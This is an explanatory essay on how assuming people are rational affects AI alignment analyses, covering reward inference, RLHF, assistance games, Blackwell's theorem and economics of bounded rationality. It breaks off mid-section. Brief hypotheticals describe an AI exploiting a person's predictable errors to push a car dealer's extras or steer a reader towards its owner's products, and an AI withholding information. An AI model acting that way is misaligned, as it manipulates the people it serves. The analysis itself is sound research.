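# Does assuming that people are rational make AI alignment analyses too optimistic or too pessimistic?

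## What alignment analyses assume about people

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people value. A system has to learn these values from what people say, choose or do, so most work in the field, including both theorems and everyday training methods, contains a model of a person. This model is a set of assumptions that connect someone's goals to their behaviour. In the simplest models, the person knows what they want and always chooses it. Real people misread, get tired, and sometimes have no opinion until asked. Alignment researchers took this simplification from economists, who have argued about it since at least the 1950s.

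Annotators are paid to compare, rate or label material used to train or test AI. Suppose an annotator reads a question that somebody put to a chatbot and two answers, A on the left and B on the right, then clicks A. The most obvious explanation is that she thinks A is better, but she would also have clicked A if she had misread B and would otherwise have preferred it, or if she always clicks the answer on the left.

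*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives the worth of each outcome to that person, and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner links the two. Someone who always picks A may want A and be good at getting it, or want B and reliably fail to get it. Watching her for longer does not help, because the result holds even with complete knowledge of how she behaves. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the theory that she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, and fails every time, is about as simple as the theory that she wants what she seems to want. Anyone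 who wants to learn her preferences from her choices must first assume something about how well she chooses, and her behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption.

### The perfect chooser and the noisy one

The strongest assumption is that the idealized human chooses perfectly. Each outcome has a number, its utility (machine learning researchers usually say reward), which is higher the more she likes the outcome. She always picks the option with the highest expected utility, given what she knows. Only preferences that meet certain conditions can be represented by such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists the classic conditions, which concern choices between gambles. She can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. No gamble is infinitely better than another. If she prefers one gamble to a second, she still prefers it after the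 same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion.

The words "given what they know" mean that the idealized human can be ignorant. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, describes the "economic man" of traditional theory as having ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and skill in computation. The idealized human needs only the preferences and the skill. An annotator who cannot check a physics derivation and picks the answer that looks more likely to be right is perfectly rational in this sense, though she may pick the wrong one.

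Hardly anyone believes that annotators never slip, so the usual model adds random error. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to unify many kinds of human feedback, the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational after a formula of the same shape in physics. With only two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

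chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two answers, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, her choices approach those of the idealized human. If β is 1, she picks A 55% of the time when it is better by 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is better by 3. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility gap, so a careless annotator who sees a large difference and a careful one who sees a small difference can pick A equally often.

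There is some evidence that errors follow this pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project that trained a language model on human comparisons, measured how often its researchers agreed about which of two summaries was better. Random choices would agree half the time. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, where one was a human-written reference. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. The formula doesn't account for this rise, which suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from details one researcher had missed, though the rise could also reflect a wish to agree.

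### Learning from the choices

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or choose. The AI starts with a range of guesses about the person's utilities and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those under which the observed choice was likely. Suppose it assumes β = 1 and thinks it equally likely that A is better by 3 or that B is better by 3. One click on A makes it 95% confident that A is better. If the gap were only 0.2 either way, the same click would make it 55% confident. If the AI assumed an idealized human, one click would make it certain, so a slip of the mouse would leave it certain of something false. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other behavior. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it continue, which is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad. A row of shoes lined up by the door is also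 evidence of what someone wants, because someone made the effort to arrange them. Each of these inferences depends on the assumed link between what people want and what they do. When that assumption is wrong, the AI has a misspecified human model.

This reached commercial AI as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better, a choice that typically took three to five seconds. One neural network learned to assign rewards that would make those choices likely under the Bradley–Terry formula, and a second learned to maximize that reward. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to text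 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their 40 contractors wrote model answers for a language model to imitate, then ranked its outputs. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained further to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

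The method can now also use labels from experts, other AI systems or programs that check a task, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The text treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated process. Pairwise comparisons remain common, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit probabilistic models of choice well.

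### Four ways to fall short of the ideal

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for one kind of mistake, noise that depends on the stakes. The annotator errs often when two answers are nearly equal and almost never when one is far better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person could err in exactly these proportions only by first estimating the worth of every option perfectly. The noisily rational human therefore evaluates every option correctly and errs only in acting on those evaluations.

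A lapse is a choice made without attending to the options, and it is equally likely whatever is at stake. Christiano and colleagues found they needed to allow for lapses, and assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. Half of those answers are right by luck, which leaves a 5% error rate even when one clip is far better than the other.

A bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show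 that the standard set-up leaves out bias, because it typically fixes a single β for everybody and so treats all error as uniform noise. Asking a thousand more people about Linda would only make the wrong answer look more secure. Similarly, a labeler may reward a chatbot's false answer for its confident tone.

The table shows what the formula gives for these mistakes when β = 1. The biased annotator overvalues the worse answer by 1, perhaps because it is longer.

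| Chance of picking the better answer | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized human | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisily rational | 55.0% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Noisily rational, 10% lapses | 54.5% | 70.8% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| Noisily rational, bias of 1 towards the worse answer | 31.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 99.3% |

The bias does far more damage than the lapses when the gaps are small, because a majority vote then picks the wrong answer. The lapses do more damage when the gaps are very large.

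The table doesn't cover annotators with no settled preference, because they have no u(A) or u(B) to put into the formula. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no view on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They accept that the standard model is reasonable where annotators share an understanding of the task, hold stable views and can express them through the interface, which is plausible when one answer is clearly better written. They are more concerned about judgements of harm or political neutrality. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

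This last departure may not be a failing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the requirement that people can rank everything is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

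These departures can produce the same votes, which makes them hard to tell apart. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A, the cause could be a true gap of 0.85 with β = 1, no gap and a habit of picking whichever answer comes first, or a huge gap and 60 annotators who never read the answers, half of whom chose A by chance. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proved more generally that, without further assumptions, comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from how closely they looked and what they pick by default. Xing also distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If one answer is fluent and subtly misleading, the true gap may be large while the votes split evenly. A reward model fitted in the usual way will then score the two answers about the same, even with more votes of the same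 sort.

### Mistakes that may not be mistakes

Simon wanted to replace economic man with a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an approach he later called bounded rationality. A perfect chess player, for example, would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and nobody plays like that. Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning they look through the options until they find one that is good enough.

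Researchers still disagree about whether such shortcuts count as errors. Kahneman and Tversky documented how the shortcuts mislead people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reply that a shortcut suited to its surroundings can beat a more elaborate method, and some very simple rules do predict better than standard statistical regression when data are scarce. Even the Linda result depends on how the question is worded. When an experimenter asked which alternative was more frequent, instead of more probable, the share of people who made the error fell from 77% to 27%.

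The dispute matters in practice for alignment because an AI that mistakes a sensible shortcut for an error will misjudge what the person wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should interpret people as making good use of limited time and thought, and should give more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier doubted a related idea. They thought it would be extremely difficult to put into practice, and objected that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

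### Too optimistic for what?

An analysis is optimistic if its result is better than what would happen with real people, and pessimistic if its result is worse. How much harm either error does depends on what the analysis was meant to establish.

Some analyses offer a guarantee that a method works. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one such argument. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judges, and training rewards the winner. Under certain assumptions, this puts an upper bound on the share of the system's outputs that are misaligned. One assumption is "good human input", meaning that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough, though not necessarily perfectly, over the questions they see. If real judges fall below this standard, the bound no longer holds, and a developer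 who trusted it has a false sense of safety. If they exceed it, the guarantee still holds but was more cautious than necessary.

Assuming that people are rational undermines an impossibility result, or a proof that something must take a lot of resources, only if real people can do better than the idealized ones. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, counts the messages that a person and an AI must exchange before their estimates of what matters in a task nearly match. Even for fully rational parties with unlimited computing power, the bound grows with the number of possible states of the task, which is often astronomical. Nayebi calls this setting a "best-case" scenario, so any inefficiency there should be worse in practice. Nayebi also criticizes debate for needing a correct and unbiased human judge. This is consistent with assuming perfectly rational agents in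 the proof, because a promise that a method will work can fail if real people fall short of the ideal, while a proof that the method must be inefficient still holds.

The claim that assuming rationality gives the best case holds only under particular conditions. Even under those conditions, an estimate based on that assumption can be too high or too low. For example, a developer who relies on a forecast of how many comparisons a reward model needs may collect too little data or pay for too much.

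Researchers also cannot directly measure whether assuming rationality makes an analysis too optimistic or too pessimistic, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward function. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how different errors affect reward inference, therefore used simulated people whose goals the experimenters had set. Researchers still need to determine, for each kind of human error, whether including it in the analysis makes alignment harder or easier, and whether the original conclusion still holds.

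## When a perfectly rational person is the best case

Nayebi's view that whatever is inefficient for ideal agents should be worse in practice assumes that no real person could do better than the idealized human in the analysis. This is true almost by definition if the idealized human is rational about everything, including how her behaviour affects the AI. But many analyses make the weaker assumption that she does her own task perfectly and ignores the AI watching her, and a person like that is only sometimes the best case.

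### The best joint plan

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, but only the human knows the goal. Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions given everything that player has seen. The robot learns about the goal by watching the human, so each of her actions can both advance the goal and give the robot information about it.

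In this game, some pair of policies, one for the human and one for the AI, earns the highest expected reward. No pair with an irrational human can earn more, because her behavior is also a policy. Acting at random doesn't help either, since her expected result is then an average over deterministic policies. The best-case claim therefore holds if the idealized human and the AI play the best pair, and if a real person's errors change only what she does. If the AI can persuade her to want something else, she is playing a different game and the comparison fails.

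To play the best pair of strategies, the human must do more than act rationally at her own task. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer that she prefers staples but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands this as a signal that she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

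In the best joint plan, she makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If every value of θ is equally likely, this raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3, so the person who ignores the robot is nearly the best case here.

### A short-sighted driver who does better

The difference can be much larger. Suppose a driver cares about either comfort or speed, with equal probability, and an AI watches her make one trip before it sets up her car for all her later ones. The traffic ahead is slow, so overtaking gains her nothing in the end. A rational driver stays in her lane whichever she cares about, so the AI learns nothing about her preference and has to guess. The trip is worth 3 to her. The AI's set-up is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 if it doesn't, or 5 on average, so her expected total is 8.

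A short-sighted driver looks only a few seconds ahead. If she cares about comfort, she stays in her lane and earns 3. If she cares about speed, she overtakes, gets stuck and earns 2. She earns only 2.5 on average, but an AI that knows how she thinks can now tell from her driving what she wants. It always chooses the right set-up and earns 10, for an average total of 12.5. The simulated drivers in *Human irrationality* revealed their preferences in much the same way.

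The AI could also interpret her choices the wrong way round. It might assume she is far-sighted, reason that nobody who cared about speed would overtake into slow traffic, and conclude that she must care about comfort. If it also takes staying in lane as a sign that she cares about speed, it always chooses the wrong set-up, and the total is 2.5.

| Driver | What the AI does | Her trip | The AI's set-up | Total |
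|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, ignores the AI | Guesses | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Short-sighted | Reads the signal correctly | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Short-sighted | Ignores the signal and guesses | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Short-sighted | Reads the signal backwards | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Rational, signals on purpose | Reads the signal correctly | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

The last row shows the best joint plan. A driver who knew how the AI would interpret her would overtake on purpose if she cared about speed, and accept a slightly worse trip. The short-sighted driver overtakes by accident. She does no better than the best joint plan, but better than the driver who is rational only about her own trip. Economists call this general pattern the theory of the second best: when one ideal condition fails, meeting the others perfectly can make the outcome worse. Here, the condition that fails is the AI's knowledge of the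 driver's goal.

### Rational behaviour that reveals too little

Something similar to the rational driver's silence occurs in many tasks. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) calculated how much a robot can learn from one of a person's actions if it assumes she acts as if she were alone. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the person can put a block at the side or on top. Only the side is right for the first shape, but both positions are equally good for the second.

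If she puts the block at the side, that is some evidence that she wants the first shape, but not proof. A robot that starts with probability b for the first shape can end up with at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes her to be. If it starts at 20%, it can reach only 33%, so it builds the second shape even if she wants the first. In the driving example, where the same action is best under both goals, the AI's belief would not change.

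The limit disappears if she chooses her actions as signals and the robot expects her to. She then puts the block on top whenever she wants the second shape, which is no worse for her, so the robot can be certain that she wants the first shape if she puts the block at the side.

However, a robot that expects signals will find them where there are none. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching someone who is allowed on both the grass and the pavement, likes them equally and happens to take the pavement. If it expects her to be teaching, it becomes too confident that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that this was allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019) used this example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* to ask whether it is worse to expect a teacher who isn't there or to fail to expect one who is.

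"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" proves that in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, expecting teaching from a person who doesn't teach is at least as bad as not expecting it from one who does. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where the person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't expect her to. A teacher, as the paper defines one, does at least as well with that robot. The person who doesn't teach does no better with a robot that expects teaching, because a robot that doesn't expect it is her best partner.

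Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the behaviour of 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. The robot designed to assume that people teach did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than the ordinary robot. One explanation, for which Milli and Dragan found evidence, is that people differ in how much they teach. It was therefore riskier to design a robot around the more sophisticated model of a person, although the best joint plan depends on that model.

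Even if people made no mistakes, the best joint plan could be hard to find because there are so many to compare. With 10 possible goals, 10 actions for the human and 10 for the AI, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs that play such a game repeatedly. It gives efficient methods that let a pair eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed plan would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a whole class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. An analysis that assumes the best joint plan therefore gives a true upper limit, but a human and an AI may fall well short of it even if both reason as well as any efficient method allows.

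### Errors that only destroy information

The idea that mistakes can only blur what a person's behaviour reveals also supports the best-case claim. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is true. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone who saw only the second, and didn't know the truth, could produce the first by adding random errors. For example, a report that is right 60% of the time is a garbling of one that is right 80% of the time, because flipping a random third of the more accurate reports produces the less accurate ones.

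According to Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as useful as another to every rational decision-maker, in every decision, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with random errors added. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a short argument for one direction. Anyone who has the first signal can add the errors herself and then do whatever she would have done with the second, so having the first can't leave her worse off. The converse, that the second signal must be a garbling of the first if the first is never less useful, is harder to prove.

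Here the decision-maker is the AI and the signal is the person's behaviour. Suppose an annotator would always click the better of two answers, but lapses flip 5% of her clicks regardless of what the answers are. An AI that saw her perfect clicks could flip 5% of them itself, so the lapses are a garbling and can't give it more information. They can't improve her own results either. If the AI makes rational use of what it sees, and the total is simply her earnings plus the AI's, a rational person is therefore at least as good as one who has lapses, even if neither person takes the AI into account.

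The short-sighted driver's error, by contrast, makes her behaviour more informative. The rational driver stays in her lane under both goals, so nobody could tell from her behaviour when the short-sighted driver would overtake. But replacing every instance of overtaking with staying in lane turns the short-sighted driver's behaviour into the rational driver's. The rational driver's behaviour is therefore a garbling of the short-sighted driver's, and by Blackwell's theorem the short-sighted driver is the better source of information. A driver who overtook whatever her goal, however, would also teach the AI nothing about what she cared about. A bias usually changes which goals lead to which actions, and this can make behaviour more or less informative.

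Noisily rational people don't fit the garbling pattern either. Their errors depend on how much is at stake, and an AI couldn't reproduce those errors from a perfectly rational person's clicks alone, because those clicks don't show the stakes.

The theorem also requires the AI to draw the right conclusions. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that is easy to adapt to this setting. Suppose an action is worth 20 if the person wants it and −30 if she doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. An AI that starts with even odds should act only if it becomes at least 60% confident that she wants it. Suppose her behaviour then provides a hint that justifies 56% confidence. An AI that overreacts and becomes 62.5% confident will act and lose about 1.9 on average each time, whereas without the hint it would have done nothing.

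An AI that underreacts can't do worse with a signal than with none, but it can do worse with a better signal than with a poorer one. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a decision-maker whose beliefs move only half as far as they should earns 5 from a coarse signal and about 4.6 from a more detailed one. Whitmeyer proved that, within a broad class of ways to update beliefs, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and can always be of some use. An AI that overestimates how reliably people choose will overreact to their choices, so more revealing behaviour could do harm.

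People may also misuse information that an AI gives them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between two settings for a computer command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. An AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that gives only the better setting. A rational person earns 4 on average with either. A noisily rational person with β = 1 earns about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. She does worse with the manual because half the time she learns that the difference is only 1, and then she chooses correctly only 73% of the time. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time.

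The rational person is still the best case in this example, but assuming that people are rational is a poor guide to what the AI should do. Emmons and colleagues proved that if both sides play optimally, there is at least one best joint plan in which the AI withholds no information overall. They also showed that for any β, there are situations in which the AI has to withhold information from a noisily rational person to get the best result.

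### From rational people to everyone else

Another argument that rational people are the best case uses worst-case results. Many impossibility results show that, whatever method the AI uses, at least one person in a given class will make it fail or take very long. Adding irrational people to a class of rational ones doesn't remove that person, so the worst case over the larger class is at least as bad. Designers can therefore treat Nayebi's lower bounds as a warning against relying on a method that must work for everybody, but this argument alone doesn't show that any particular irrational person will be slower.

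In the driving example, an AI that assumes the driver wants comfort when she stays in her lane and speed when she overtakes gets a total of 8 with the rational driver and 12.5 with the short-sighted one. Its worst result across the two is 8, and no AI can guarantee more, because 8 is the most any AI can get with the rational driver. This limit applies only to the guarantee, not to the result with the short-sighted driver or to an average across drivers. If nine out of ten drivers were short-sighted, this AI would average about 12.

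For a worst-case result to carry over from a smaller class of people to a larger one, the larger class also has to contain the smaller. For example, a researcher might model annotators as noisily rational, with β between 0.5 and 2. That class excludes the idealized human, whose β is infinite, so a worst-case result about her doesn't carry over to the annotators. It might still be true of them, but the researcher would need a separate argument to show that. Guarantees carry over in the opposite direction, from the larger class to the smaller.

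### Questions to ask of a best-case claim

Whether a perfectly rational person is the best case can depend on what the analysis measures, whether the AI knows how a real person errs, and whether it adapts to her errors or exploits them.

Different measures can give opposite answers about the same two people, so a result about one measure may not hold for another. The rational driver is the better case if we measure the value of her own trip, at 3 against 2.5, but the short-sighted driver is better if we measure how often the AI identifies the goal, at 100% against 50%. Which driver has the higher total depends on how much the right set-up from the AI is worth. If it is worth 10, the short-sighted driver does better, at 12.5 against 8. If it is worth 1, the two tie at 3.5, and if it is worth less than that, the rational driver does better.

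The AI's knowledge of the error matters at least as much as the error itself. If the AI reads the short-sighted driver correctly with probability q, the total is 2.5 + 10q, which exceeds the rational driver's 8 only if q is above 55%. The AI can easily meet that standard in this example, because so much depends on the set-up and overtaking is such a clear signal. With the short-sighted driver, an AI that had no idea what overtaking means would do slightly worse than with the rational one, and an AI that was confidently wrong would do far worse. The claim that a rational person is the best case is therefore more plausible if the AI has to use a fixed and mistaken model of people than if it can learn how each person errs. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an assistant of the second kind, which makes proposals, models the user as having limited powers of judgement, and uses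 her responses to update its beliefs about what she wants.

An AI that knows how someone errs can also take advantage of her. The totals above all depend on the AI working for the driver. If it worked for a car dealer instead, it would learn from her overtaking which expensive extras to push, and she would lose money because her behaviour is easy to interpret. Likewise, an AI that gives a noisily rational reader a short summary instead of a manual could use the summary to help her or to steer her towards whatever the AI's owner sells.

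Random error may even protect people from AI systems that have aims of their own. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses a person who reports her beliefs honestly and then chooses partly at random, favouring the options that seem better. The paper suggests that she may be imperfectly rational, or that she may be a strategic person who has committed herself to this behaviour in return for more robust guarantees. One likely reason it helps is that a slightly misleading argument can reverse the choice of someone who always takes the option that looks best, but only shifts the odds for someone who chooses partly at random.

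## What economists found when they dropped perfect rationality

The short-sighted driver did better than the rational one because the AI didn't know what she wanted. Since the 1950s, economists have used theory, laboratory experiments and the records of real firms to study situations like this, where people make mistakes and something else is already wrong. The mistakes made things worse in some cases, but in others they did little harm or made up for the other problem.

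### The theory of the second best

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster started with the conditions that an economy meets at its best possible outcome. Each condition requires a trade-off people would accept to match one that production allows. They then supposed that something, such as a tax or a monopoly, permanently broke one condition. Maximizing under that extra constraint adds a term to the other conditions, so the best achievable outcome usually violates their original versions too.

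Suppose one factory is the only seller of a chemical that costs 2 per tonne to make. The price buyers will pay starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each further tonne. The factory earns most by making only 4 tonnes, while competing factories would make 8. If the chemical does no other harm, breaking up the monopoly raises the total benefit from 24 to 32. If each tonne also does 4 worth of damage to a river, breaking up the monopoly lowers the total from 8 to 0, because competing factories make twice as much and so pollute twice as much. Breaking up the monopoly helps if the damage is below 2 per tonne and hurts if it is above 2.

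The theorem therefore shows that removing a flaw can do harm, but it doesn't show when this will happen. *Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, says the outcome depends on how the flaws relate to the rest of the economy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a more hostile essay, dismisses the whole exercise as filling "imaginary economic boxes". That criticism is weaker when someone has measured the flaws.

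### Employees who didn't switch

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, measured inertia in employees' choices of health plan at a large firm, using six years of records on their plans and medical claims. In one year the firm changed its menu of plans and made everyone choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even though premiums had changed a good deal. Some employees were now in a plan that was worse for them than another on the menu, whatever their medical bills, and most of them stayed in it. New employees, who had no existing plan to stay in, chose quite differently from similar colleagues who had joined earlier.

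Handel fitted a model of choice that separates this inertia from employees' health and their dislike of risk. On average, employees behaved as if switching plans cost them about $2,000. Handel then simulated a policy that removed three quarters of the inertia, as reminders or clearer information might. With premiums held fixed, the policy raised employees' welfare by about 5% of what they paid in premiums. When premiums could adjust, the same policy lowered welfare by about 8% and roughly doubled the existing loss from adverse selection.

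Adverse selection means that people who expect high medical bills are the most eager to buy generous insurance, which raises its price and drives healthier people away. For example, a plan might have equal numbers of healthy members, who cost $2,000 a year each, and sick members, who cost $6,000, and charge everyone the average, $4,000. Insurance is worth $3,000 to a healthy member, because she values the security as well as the expected payments, so she overpays by $1,000 and stays only through inertia. If a reminder prompts all the healthy members to leave, each of them gains $1,000. The premium for the sick members then rises to $6,000, and each of them loses $2,000. The combined loss is $1,000 for each pair of one healthy and one sick member, even though every healthy member made a better choice for herself.

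Handel's result depends on how premiums respond, and at this firm they followed the costs of the people in each plan. Inertia does more harm where it lets insurers keep prices high without losing customers, and less good where a regulator compensates insurers for taking on sicker people. The welfare figures also depend on why people stayed in their plans. People who never opened the letter made a mistake, but those who opened it and decided that changing plans would be too much trouble may not have.

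### When other people amplify a mistake

In the insurance example, premiums turned an individual improvement into a loss. Other people's behaviour can have a similar effect, and its direction often depends on whether actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if each person wants to do more of something when others do more of it, as when a shop raises its prices because its rivals have raised theirs. Actions are substitutes if each person then wants to do less, as when drivers take side roads because the motorway is crowded.

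Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive people have more than their share of influence when the two kinds mix. Under complements the naive people do. A short calculation shows why. Say a share n of people are naive and get their action wrong by d, and each rational person moves by s whenever the average moves by 1. The average error D is the naive people's contribution, n × d, plus the rational people's response to it, (1 − n) × s × D. Solving for D gives:

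D = n × d / (1 − (1 − n) × s)

If 10% of people are naive, the average error is 36% of d when s is 0.8 and about 6% when s is −0.8. The rational people do what is best for themselves in both cases, but they follow the naive minority when actions are complements and offset it when actions are substitutes.

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2008) tested this in the laboratory. Subjects set prices, and the experimenters made a change to the money supply that everyone could foresee. Perfectly rational subjects would have adjusted all prices immediately and in proportion, leaving real earnings unchanged. Instead, prices were held back by money illusion (thinking in sums of money rather than what the money buys) and by anchoring to the old prices. Prices still reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly under strategic substitutes, where subjects gain by moving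 their prices in the opposite direction to others'. They moved very slowly under strategic complements, where subjects gain by moving in the same direction, and the effects on real outcomes were relatively large.

The subjects' expectations were also considerably more rational under substitutes. This suggests that a person's rationality depends partly on the situation. Someone who expects everyone else's prices to stay the same will be nearly right if those prices move slowly, and so has little reason to think harder. According to Waldman, Cooper and Schneider (2017), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, the earlier theory and experiments also indicate that markets are less likely to match the rational model under complements.

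A larger error is not always worse for the people who make it. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) models firms that choose how sophisticated their data analysis should be. The firms underestimate how strongly customers react to prices, so they charge too much. If the firms' actions are complements, they earn more than they would if each responded perfectly to the others, because one firm's high price encourages its rivals to raise theirs. If the actions are substitutes, they earn less. The higher prices leave customers worse off in both cases.

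### Markets of random traders

Some economists have argued that a well-designed institution hardly needs rational people. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can all call out prices and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that buyers could not pay more than the item was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than it cost them. The programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of these auctions comes largely from their structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

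A market with four traders shows how much it matters to forbid trading at a loss. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply it at costs of 2 and 8. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. If nobody may trade at a loss and trading continues until no acceptable deal is left, the worst possible result is a gain of 6, which happens when the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 8 and the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 2. Without the restriction, the buyer at 6 could buy from the seller at 8, for a combined loss of 2.

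Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that this ban on losing trades is itself a form of rationality. Gode and Sunder presented it as a budget constraint that the market enforces. But a real budget limits what a buyer can pay, which may be far more than the item is worth to her. The market also can't enforce the ban, because its organizers don't know how much she values the item. A trader who refuses every losing deal is individually rational in the usual economic sense. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban, the market of random traders was no longer efficient, so Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behaviour mattered as well as the market's rules.

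They also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled down. In their comparison, prices within a trading period typically had a standard deviation of 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with simulated traders who learned in a simple way from earlier bids and trades. Matching the human markets therefore took some learning, but much less than full rationality. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* adds that the original efficiency result depends on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. Random choice does little damage in these markets if somebody has already ruled out the worst choices and the rules suit the traders.

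### Jurors who think about when their vote counts

Errors can also make a group safer than rational behaviour would. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring a unanimous verdict may not protect the innocent if jurors are strategic, even though it lets a single doubter block a conviction.

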